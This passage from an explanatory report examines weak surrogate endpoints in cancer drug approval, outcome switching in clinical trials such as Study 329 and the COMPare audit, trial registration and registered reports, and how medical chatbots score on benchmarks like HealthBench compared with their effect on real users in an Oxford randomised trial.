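| 6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The best-fit line for both cancers is y = 0.5x, so each extra month without progression goes with an extra half-month of life. But the trials lie half a month from the line in cancer A and a full month in cancer B, so R² is 0.84 for A and 0.57 for B.

Suppose a new drug delays progression by four months. The line predicts two extra months of life in either cancer. Statisticians express the uncertainty in this prediction as a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which a new trial's result should fall 95 times in 100. The interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 months in cancer A, so the drug very probably extends life, but from −1 to 5 months in cancer B, so the drug might shorten life.

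The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest gain in the surrogate for which the whole prediction interval lies above zero. It is about 3.1 months in cancer A and 6.2 months in cancer B, so doubling the scatter doubles the delay that a company must show. The company must also allow for error in its own trial. The 5.5-month gain in E2100 would have exceeded the threshold for cancer A, but the gains of 0.9 to 2.9 months in the later trials would not.

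Kemp and Prasad distrust such thresholds because analysts can try many values until one happens to work. This is a fair complaint about cut-offs found by searching, but it applies less to a threshold calculated from the prediction interval, which has only one value once the analysts have decided which trials to include.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of new drugs, sets its cut-offs for R, the correlation coefficient. It accepts a surrogate as valid if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for R is at least 0.85, and rejects it if the upper end is 0.70 or less. It treats the validity of any other surrogate as unclear. Van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* that the corresponding values of R² are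 0.72 and 0.49. A surrogate with an R of 0.70 therefore accounts for less than half of the variation in survival effects.

Kemp and Prasad concede that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and applying them to confidence limits makes them strict. In cancer A, R is 0.92, but with only eight trials its confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to nearly 1, which IQWiG would class as unclear. Raising the lower limit to 0.85 would take roughly 43 trials with the same R.

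Some surrogates predict overall survival very well. Across 15 trials of drug treatment after surgery for colon cancer, effects on disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.9. Most surrogates are less reliable. A systematic review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival found a high correlation in 15, a medium one in 16 and a low one (an R of 0.70 or below) in 34, even by a lenient standard that used R rather than R² and ignored the confidence interval. The Institute for Progress notes that progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, where the FDA had accepted it for bevacizumab.

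Of the 55 approvals based on surrogates between 2009 and 2014, 36 had no trial-level study of the surrogate, and only 3 used a surrogate with a correlation (R) of at least 0.85. Existing studies also miss much of the evidence. In the five reviews with the most thorough searches, reviewers found 684 trials with relevant data but could obtain the data for only 352.

Pertuzumab, another breast-cancer drug, shows why a measurement that predicts how individual patients fare may not predict whether a drug extends survival. Patients do better if they have a pathological complete response, meaning that no cancer cells remain in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. In one trial, adding pertuzumab raised the share of patients with this response from 29 to 46 per cent, and the FDA granted accelerated approval. Across 12 trials, however, effects on complete response had explained only 24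 per cent of the variation in effects on survival (R² = 0.24). Olivier and colleagues describe the confirmatory trial, in which 94.1 per cent of patients on pertuzumab were alive and free of invasive cancer after three years, compared with 93.2 per cent on placebo. The gap had grown to 2.7 percentage points by eight years, but overall survival had not improved at the third interim analysis. The FDA converted the accelerated approval to regular approval without evidence that the drug improved overall survival.

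Flaws in measurement can weaken the link further. When patients leave a trial before their cancer progresses, statisticians censor them, counting them only up to their last scan. Everolimus delayed progression in trials but did not extend life. Jamal and colleagues report that 35 per cent of patients on the drug in these trials were censored, compared with 20 per cent of the control group. If the frailest patients stop because of side effects, the drug looks better than it is because those who remain are healthier.

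### The case for early approval

When a drug works, waiting for survival data means that some patients die before they can get it. *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* (Trapani, Tay-Teo and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which a third of the medicines were approved on a surrogate at least four years before survival results were published. The typical time saved is probably much shorter. Schnog and colleagues cite an analysis that estimated a median saving of about 11 months when a trial measures progression-free survival instead of overall survival.

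Eleven months is still a long time for someone who expects to live for two years, but getting a drug early helps patients only if the drug extends or improves their lives. Researchers could identify only six of the 36 audited drugs that had done either. The other 30 exposed patients to side effects and expense for an uncertain benefit.

Companies do not always use surrogates to save time. Kemp and Prasad compare two drugs for the same type of breast cancer. T-DM1's developers tested it for survival in patients whose earlier treatment had failed, while pertuzumab's tested it for a surrogate, progression-free survival, in newly treated patients. Both trials took between three and four years to produce results, but using the surrogate gave pertuzumab's maker access to a larger market.

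The argument for accepting surrogates is stronger for patients with no good alternative. Even Kemp and Prasad would accept an untested surrogate for a rare or dire cancer with few treatments, if a trial measuring survival or quality of life had already recruited all its patients. But researchers use the phrase "unmet medical need" very freely. Of 237 cancer indications they had described this way, 55 had more than 1,000 new cases a year, at least five recommended treatments and a five-year survival rate above 50 per cent.

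Another serious objection is that overall survival can also mislead. Many trials allow crossover, in which control patients receive the new drug once their cancer progresses. If a drug adds six months of life whenever a patient takes it, and every control patient crosses over, both groups gain six months and the trial shows no difference in survival. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) told the FDA that crossover is often essential in life-threatening disease because it encourages patients to enrol, and that statisticians can adjust for it if they specify the method in advance. Crossover cannot explain everything that went wrong with bevacizumab, though. Patients cross over only after progression, so it could not have reduced the gain in progression-free survival from 5.5 months to 0.9.

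A lack of crossover can make early treatment look more beneficial than it is. When a drug already extends life in late-stage cancer and investigators want to know whether earlier use is better, control patients should cross over to the drug if their cancer progresses. Otherwise the trial compares early use with no use. Osimertinib, a lung-cancer drug, delayed recurrence after surgery and later showed a gain of 10 percentage points in five-year survival. But Olivier and colleagues found that 37 per cent of the control patients had a recurrence and never received osimertinib, so some of the gain may have come from having the drug at all rather than having it early. This makes the survival gain weaker evidence that delayed recurrence is a good surrogate.

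Faster trials also attract investment. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study which estimated that cutting a year from time to market raises research spending by 7 to 23 per cent. This helps patients if the surrogate is reliable, but with a weak surrogate the same incentive draws money towards drugs that do well on scans and may not help patients.

### US rules since 2022

Congress tightened accelerated approval in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. More than a year after approval, some companies had not enrolled any patients in their confirmatory trial or even settled its design, according to Crowell's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. The FDA can now require the trial to be under way before approving the drug. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that Pazdur told a conference the agency would refuse even a drug that had proved safe and effective if its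 confirmatory trial was not under way.

Approval can make a confirmatory trial harder to run, because once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to accept a chance of not receiving it. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, lists the expected effect of approval on enrolment among the matters the agency will consider. In draft guidance from March 2023, the agency had urged companies to rely on randomised trials, according to The Cancer Letter's *Draft guidance on accelerated approval urges reliance on randomized controlled trials* (2023).

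In August 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance recommending overall survival as the primary outcome where feasible. If a randomised trial uses another primary outcome, the guidance says the company should still collect survival data and plan in advance how to check whether the drug shortens life. The agency's reason was that several cancer drugs had acted against tumours but worsened survival because their toxicity outweighed the benefit, a pattern that recalls CAST. The guidance also advises limiting crossover mainly to diseases with few or no other treatments. A commentator in Targeted Oncology supported the aim but warned of higher costs, slower enrolment and later results. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in February 2026.

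Both reforms leave large gaps. The survival guidance concerns randomised trials, but 67 of the 93 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2017 were based on single-arm trials. The 2022 law covers only accelerated approvals. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate, and the law does not require a confirmatory trial for those.

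## Outcome switching in registered trials, and what registration changed

The dispute over bevacizumab concerned whether a declared outcome, progression-free survival, mattered to patients. A trial of the antidepressant paroxetine raised a different problem, because the outcomes that made the drug look effective had not been named in the trial's protocol.

SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran Study 329 at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada from 1994 to 1998. The investigators randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. According to *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), the protocol specified two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton depression scale, on which a higher score means worse depression. The first was the average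 fall in score over the eight weeks. The second was the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score at least halved or ended at 8 or below. The six secondary outcomes included measures of everyday functioning, self-perception and relapse. The protocol also treated a 4-point difference in scores as large enough to matter clinically.

Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". Of the eight measures they reported, paroxetine did significantly better than placebo on four, none of which was in the protocol. These were remission (a final score of 8 or below), the scale's single question on depressed mood, a similar question from a diagnostic interview, and the share of patients whom clinicians rated as much or very much improved.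 The paper's tables included the disappointing primary results, but its abstract listed only the four favourable results.

Remission differs from the protocol's definition of response by a single condition. Keller and colleagues reported both:

| Outcome | Paroxetine (90 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response (score halved, or final score of 8 or below) | 67% | 55% | 0.11 |
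| Remission (final score of 8 or below) | 63% | 46% | 0.02 |

Eight patients on placebo and three on paroxetine had halved their score without getting down to 8. Leaving those 11 out of the count turned a non-significant result into a significant one. Remission is a sensible outcome, and a trial that had named it in advance could fairly have reported this result as a success.

GSK's internal report on the trial states that the four extra outcomes were in an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. If so, nobody could have picked the outcomes for their results. But the plan is not in the report, and Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for it without success. The company maintained that the 2001 paper "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors".

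Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial using the protocol and the patients' individual data. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Paroxetine's 1.6-point advantage over placebo was well short of the 4 points specified in the protocol and was not statistically significant (P = 0.20). Neither drug beat placebo on any outcome in the protocol. These figures matched those in GSK's own report, so the company had calculated them correctly.

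The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine. The company had coded such events as "emotional lability", a term that few doctors would read as a warning of suicide. This finding depends more on the reanalysts' judgement than the efficacy finding does, because they reclassified events and read the full case records of only 93 patients. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that two of them had worked for plaintiffs in lawsuits over the drug. The reanalysts coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and they released their data for others to check.

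ClinicalTrials.gov did not exist when Study 329 began, so readers of the 2001 paper had no public list of outcomes to compare it with. The discrepancies came to light largely through documents released in a lawsuit. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, those documents also showed that a medical communications company had drafted the paper, though the paper's named authors deny this. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. The journal attached its first warning to the paper in September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge later dismissed the suit.

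### The arithmetic of choosing afterwards

By the FDA's formula for multiple endpoints, the chance that a useless drug will seem to work on at least one of k independent outcomes is 1 − 0.975ᵏ. If false signs of harm count too, each test has a 95 per cent chance of correctly showing nothing, and the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

The table applies both formulas to the numbers of outcomes in Study 329.

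| Outcomes tested | Any significant result | A significant result in the drug's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 (the protocol's primary outcomes) | 10% | 5% |
| 8 (the measures in the 2001 paper) | 34% | 18% |
| 28 (the measures in GSK's report) | 76% | 51% |

The real chances were lower, because the outcomes were far from independent. A patient whose mood improves will score better on most measures of depression. If all 28 measures had been perfectly correlated, the chance of a false positive would have stayed at 5 per cent, the same as for a single test. The overlap also makes four favourable results much weaker evidence than they appear, since one group of patients who happened to do well could have produced all four.

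Counting outcomes understates the freedom that investigators have. GSK's report compared each of two drugs with placebo on the 28 measures, using two ways of handling patients who dropped out, which makes 112 comparisons. As a safeguard, the protocol allowed comparisons between pairs of groups only if an overall test across the three groups was significant. The 2001 paper reported the pairwise comparisons without mentioning the overall test.

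A single named outcome can have several definitions. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The estimated odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a very large benefit, to 0.94, almost none, and the P value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis did not suggest that the original investigators had chosen their definition unfairly. But a protocol that listed the outcome only as "bleeding" would have permitted any of the eight definitions.

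### COMPare

Study 329 might have been an exception from a laxer period. A team at the University of Oxford checked every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015, to find out how the journals handled outcomes once registration was routine. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of standards for reporting trials. CONSORT allows investigators to change their outcomes after a trial starts if they declare and explain the change in the paper.

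In *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a researcher took each trial's list of planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if none could be found, from the register entry as it stood when the trial began. The researcher then searched the paper and its appendices for every outcome on the list, and noted any outcomes added without disclosure. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. If the investigators had openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. AI developers' release reports seldom come with a list of outcomes specified in advance.

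The 67 trials had declared 97 primary and 818 secondary outcomes. The papers left out 386 of these, 19 primary and 367 secondary. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new. An early tally by the project, still widely quoted, gave 354 omitted and 357 added. Only 9 of the 67 trials had nothing to correct. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

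| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

A journal's willingness to print corrections is a poor guide to how well it reported outcomes. The *New England Journal* refused every correction letter but had the best record on primary outcomes, although its papers omitted more than half of the secondary ones. The *BMJ* and *Annals* published every letter online and did badly on primary outcomes, but they had so few trials that chance could easily explain their figures. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter, by which time many doctors would have read the trial and turned to other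 papers.

Editors gave several reasons for refusing letters or rejecting the criticism. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* cited lack of space, which is hard to accept when the average paper included more than five outcomes that nobody had planned. The *New England Journal* pointed out that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and the register. This is true, but each comparison took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours, and a doctor who reads several trials a week will not do it. *JAMA* said that errors in the register were the responsibility of the people who run it. The *New England Journal* denied ever requiring authors to follow CONSORT.

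The *Annals* editors made a more substantial objection, that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because investigators sometimes learn during a trial that a planned outcome was a poor choice. They are right about this. The researchers testing gamma-interferon, for instance, avoided rejecting an effective drug by dropping their original laboratory measure. But CONSORT already permits such changes provided the paper mentions them, and across the 67 trials the papers identified just 14 per cent of their new outcomes as new.

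The editors of *Annals* also argued that none of the discrepancies altered the interpretation of their trials. COMPare cannot settle this, because the team deliberately did not judge whether a discrepancy mattered. Its totals count a dropped secondary questionnaire the same as a dropped primary outcome. The 13 trials, about one in five, that omitted at least one primary outcome altogether are therefore more worrying than the totals. Only one of the 58 trials the team wrote about received a formal correction to its outcomes.

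### How often investigators switch, and in which direction

Other researchers have found that primary outcomes change at similar or higher rates. Jones and colleagues (2015) reviewed 27 studies comparing planned with published outcomes, and in the median study 31 per cent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. A later meta-analysis of 89 articles, cited by Prieto and colleagues, also found a rate of about a third.

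The rate was higher still among trials of COVID-19 drugs. In *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022) could compare the register with the report for 212 trials, and found that 104 (49 per cent) had switched a primary outcome. In 39 trials the investigators had replaced the primary outcome completely, while in 21 they had changed only when or how they measured it. Many of these changes may have been sensible, since doctors were learning about a new disease while the trials were running, but only 16 of the 104 reports acknowledged the change. Peer review hardly helped, as only one of 78 trials that first appeared as preprints (papers posted online before review) had added a justification for switching when it came out in a journal.

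Peer reviewers may cause some undeclared additions, so an unplanned result in a paper does not prove that the investigators went looking for it. Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, surveyed 258 authors of trials in leading journals. Only 3 per cent said that an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, but 36 per cent had received requests for extra analyses. About three-quarters of the resulting articles did not identify these analyses as unplanned. Fewer than a third of the authors invited replied, so the percentages are rough.

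A switch does the most damage when investigators make it because of the results. Several teams have therefore checked whether switches tend to replace a non-significant primary outcome with a significant one. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that 19 of the 23 switches they could assess favoured significant results. A study of trials in high-impact journals found the same in 54 of 82. However, *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) found this pattern in only 6 of 16.

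These small samples leave out some of the most suspicious cases. To tell whether a switch favoured significant results, a researcher needs results for both the old outcome and the new one, but investigators who drop an outcome often don't publish its result. Jones and colleagues therefore thought their own estimate, about half of the trials where this could be checked, was probably too low.

Biased switching also appears to be much less common than the overall rates suggest. Prieto and colleagues describe a review of 600 trials in which only 6 of the 123 with a traceable protocol or register entry were judged to be at high risk of this bias. However, investigators who leave a good record are probably more careful than the rest, and nobody could assess the other 477. A reasonable reading is that investigators change a primary outcome in about a third of trials, usually without disclosing it,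 and that in an unknown but smaller share they do so to turn a failure into a success.

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, examined 216 registered trials of cancer drugs and found outcome switching in 18 per cent. The rate was lower in trials with only commercial funding (10 per cent) than in those with only non-profit funding (22 per cent). One possible reason is that companies often hire professional contractors who plan a trial in detail before it starts, which leaves less to change later. Companies may also leave more of their failed trials unpublished, which would make the published ones look better than they should.

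In 11 of the 39 cancer trials with a switched outcome, the investigators had replaced a clinical outcome with a surrogate. Those surrogates may be poor proxies for the outcomes they replaced.

### How registration came in

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, under a 1997 law meant mainly to help patients with serious diseases find trials they could join. Few investigators had a strong reason to register, and those who registered could leave out the outcomes they planned to measure.

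Study 329 helped change this. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud, alleging that the company had suppressed and misreported its trials of paroxetine in children, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts. GSK settled within months and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of most leading general journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. From July 2005 investigators had to register a new trial, with its primary outcome, before enrolling the first patient. The rule was effective because a trial is worth much less to the people who run it if they cannot publish it in a major journal.

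In 2007, Congress required sponsors to register most later-stage trials of drugs and devices and to post results for many of them. A 2016 federal rule specified what an entry must contain.

### The heart trials before and after 2000

Striking evidence that registration changed results comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8 per cent) did. If the true success rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 2,000.

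Kaplan and Irvin suggest that investigators in the earlier period could measure many things and present the most successful as the main result, whereas those in the later period had publicly declared their primary outcome. They report that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to promote those results, as many as 14 of the 25 could have claimed success, almost exactly the same rate as in the earlier period.

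Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against two of the other possible explanations. The share of trials using a placebo had not changed, which suggests that later treatments were not being compared more often with effective drugs, a harder test. Industry co-funding also made no difference to the chance of a positive result.

Better standard care is a more serious alternative explanation. By 2000 many heart patients were already taking aspirin, statins and drugs for blood pressure, so fewer of them had heart attacks and a new treatment had less to prevent. Suppose, for example, that a drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks and that investigators test it on 5,000 patients, with another 5,000 on placebo. If patients on placebo have a 10 per cent risk of a heart attack, the trial has a 94 per cent chance of finding a significant benefit. If better care has already cut that risk to 5 per cent, the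 chance falls to about 67 per cent.

That is a large drop, but much smaller than the fall from 57 to 8 per cent. Better care can explain most of the difference only if the new treatments also prevented a much smaller share of the remaining heart attacks. This may well have happened, because a second drug often adds little when the first already acts on the same cause, and researchers had presumably tested many of the most promising ideas before 2000.

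The timing also makes it difficult to attribute the whole change to registration. A large heart trial takes years, so investigators who published in 2001 or 2002 had mostly chosen their outcomes in the 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registrants did not have to list outcomes at that time, and the journal editors' rule was still several years away. Earlier trials also had some constraints. CAST, for example, had a primary outcome fixed in advance and an independent board that monitored its data. Some of the change may therefore reflect a general tightening of standards, of which registration was one part.

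Every trial in the later group was registered, and no trial in the earlier group was registered in advance, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Comparing the 17 early successes with their original protocols would be a more direct test. If most of them reported their planned outcome, registration could not explain the decline.

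Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado compared cancer trials published in 2015. Investigators had switched the primary outcome in 14 per cent of trials registered before recruitment began and in 24 per cent of those registered afterwards. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06), and investigators who register on time may be more careful in other ways. But late registration can also hide switching, because investigators who register after seeing the data can enter the favourable outcome as though they had planned it, and the paper will then match the register. The true gap could therefore be wider than ten points.

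Registration probably reduced selective reporting, but by much less than the heart trials suggest at first. Goldacre and colleagues saw little sign of a strong overall improvement since 2005, and a dramatic improvement seems unlikely when about a third of trials have discrepancies.

### Late entries, vague entries and missing results

Registration can hold investigators to a plan only if they register in time, and many do not. Kapp and colleagues found that 37 per cent of COVID-19 drug trials were registered after they started, and Pellat and colleagues found the same for 49 per cent of the colorectal cancer trials in their sample. Registering a trial after the last patient has finished treatment is of little use, but some of these delays were harmless. Most of the late COVID-19 registrations came within a month of the start, when investigators had few results to look at and, in a pandemic,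 good reason to hurry.

Vague registry entries cause a different problem. An investigator who registers "change in depression" has complied with the registration whether the paper reports the average score, the response rate or the remission rate, and at whichever week looks best. To prevent this, the entry has to specify the week and how each group's results will be summarised, such as by an average or by the share of patients above a threshold. Vagueness also distorts counts of outcome switching, because investigators who register an imprecise outcome can avoid being counted as switchers. Pellat and colleagues, for example, set aside three trials because the registered outcome was too imprecise to compare with the published one.

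For one trial in *Annals*, Goldacre's team found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registers and a protocol, all from the same period. The investigators could probably have pointed to a document that supported whichever outcomes they published.

Registers can also hold a trial's results, which gives readers a way around selective publication. Prieto and colleagues cite a comparison of 110 trials that had both posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov and published them in a journal. One-fifth gave different values for the primary outcome in the two places. In 33 of the 38 cases where the counts of serious side effects differed, the register had the higher number. But investigators often don't post results. Of 164 COVID-19 trials whose register could display results, only 27 had posted any when Kapp and colleagues checked.

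All of this depends on someone comparing the registered outcomes with the published ones. Journal editors are best placed to do this, because they see the paper before publication and can ask the authors to explain any mismatch. The check would take them less time than it took Goldacre's team, who had to be certain of every discrepancy before accusing anyone in print. The *BMJ* already uses the register as its main source for planned outcomes. In April 2016, after its dispute with the team, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit their protocol for publication with the trial, though it told journalists it had planned the change earlier.

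### Registered reports

In a registered report, the journal decides whether to publish a study before the results exist. The researchers submit their question, methods, outcomes and analysis plan for peer review before any data come in. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. Once the study is done, reviewers check the full paper to see that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence, but they cannot reject it because the result is dull. The researchers may add unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

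This deals with weaknesses of ordinary registration. Reviewers have the plan when they read the final paper, so they routinely compare the two, which readers rarely do. Researchers also have much less to gain from switching outcomes, since a null result will be published anyway. Experts see the outcome before the study starts and can object to a poor proxy while there is still time to replace it, which is not the role of a clerk who accepts entries for a public register.

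The journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013, and most of the evidence on them comes from psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested in each paper was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. A success rate of 96 per cent isn't believable for a field that tests uncertain ideas with modest samples, so much of the gap must come from failures that ordinary papers leave out or rework.

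Some of the difference in success rates may come from the choice of hypotheses. Researchers might prefer a registered report when they doubt an idea, because the journal will publish a negative result. Many registered reports also repeat earlier studies, sometimes because researchers suspect the original finding was wrong. But among the 30 registered reports that tested a new idea, the success rate was still only 50 per cent.

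Registered reports would be no improvement if they produced more null results by encouraging dull or careless work. Soderberg and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, asked 353 researchers to judge registered reports alongside similar ordinary papers. The judges rated the registered reports clearly higher for rigour of methods and analysis, and about the same for novelty and creativity. They could often tell which format they were reading, so those who already favoured registered reports may have rated them generously. The papers were also not randomly assigned to a format, and researchers who volunteer for early review may do better work in any case.

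Registered reports remain rare for clinical trials. Before enrolling patients, investigators already have to wait for the ethics committee, the funder and often the regulator. With a registered report, they would also have to wait for a journal's reviewers, and any change the reviewers asked for could send the protocol back to all three.

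## Medical chatbots: test scores and the people who used them

Registration can hold investigators to the outcome they declared, even if they chose a poor one. Developers of medical chatbots usually measure success by how well a model answers medical questions. Researchers have now tested, with members of the public and in clinics, whether good answers lead to better decisions or better health.

### From exam questions to HealthBench

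Early medical benchmarks took their questions from exams, such as the medical licensing exams used in MedQA. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer 90 per cent of US licensing questions correctly, according to VentureBeat. Exam questions are easy to mark, but the examiner has already gathered the relevant facts about the patient and written them down in order.

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which uses conversations instead. The Decoder reported that the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a user message that the model has to answer. The doctors also wrote a rubric for each conversation. According to TechRound, the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty for bad advice. An LLM judge based on GPT-4.1 scores the answers.

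In an invented example, a user reports a sudden, violent headache and a stiff neck. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining why and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and it deducts 8 for suggesting rest and painkillers. A reply that tells the user to call an ambulance and explains why gets 15 of the 20 available points, a score of 0.75, whether or not the user then makes the call.

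HealthBench is much harder than a licensing exam. OpenAI reported that its 2024 model GPT-4o scored 32 per cent and that o3, a later model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 59.8 per cent. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that average scores doubled within a year. But worst-case performance was a third lower, and models remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

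Developers cite these scores as evidence of progress for users. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a "substantial step forward in health" for ChatGPT's free users, relying partly on HealthBench and a successor, HealthBench Professional. The company says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

On HealthBench Professional, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0 and doctors scored 43.7, although the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). About a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which would, if anything, have lowered the models' scores. A greater limitation is that the test scored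 only replies and did not record what patients did next.

### The Oxford trial

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which a University of Oxford team tested what people do with a chatbot's advice. The 1,298 participants were selected to resemble the UK's adult population. The team preregistered the trial and released a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026.

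Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache on a night out with friends, and agreed on the right answers. Each participant had to say what the condition might be and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mainly a search engine.

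When the team gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5 per cent of cases, compared with 47.0 per cent for the control group, which worked without a chatbot. The chatbot users chose the right course of action in at most 44.2 per cent of cases, no better than the control group.

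The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that Llama 3, when tested without users, named a relevant condition in 99.2 per cent of cases but recommended the right action in only 48.8 per cent.

Some participants left out relevant details. One, given a gallstones scenario, described severe stomach pain after a takeaway but did not say where it hurt. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Lumley (2026), in *Medical chatbots*, compares two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One stressed that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot told them to call an ambulance. The other left this out, and the chatbot advised them to lie down in a dark room.

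Lumley, a biostatistician, points out that doctors learn to ask the questions that bring out such facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctors' diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. An exam question gives the model the relevant history, so the model doesn't have to ask for it.

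More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7 per cent of cases on its own and in 65.7 per cent of its conversations, a drop of 29 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 31 points between those conversations and the final answers. On average, the models suggested 2.2 conditions and participants settled on 1.33, of which about a third were correct. A list that includes the right condition counts as a success when the model is tested alone, but it is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which item is right.

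Recruiting 1,300 people takes time, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. The Oxford team tried this, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases. This was closer to the human result than 94.9 per cent was, but a developer comparing it with the control group's 47.0 per cent would have wrongly concluded that the chatbots helped.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users are more easily satisfied than real ones and give chatbots much more positive feedback. A simulator trained on real users' messages behaved more like real users, so simulation may improve. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated patients that helped to test medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, and concludes that developers still need to monitor live conversations.

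The Oxford trial was itself artificial, since its participants were not ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may ask differently about their own health. The team also used the models without the background instructions that finished products such as ChatGPT add.

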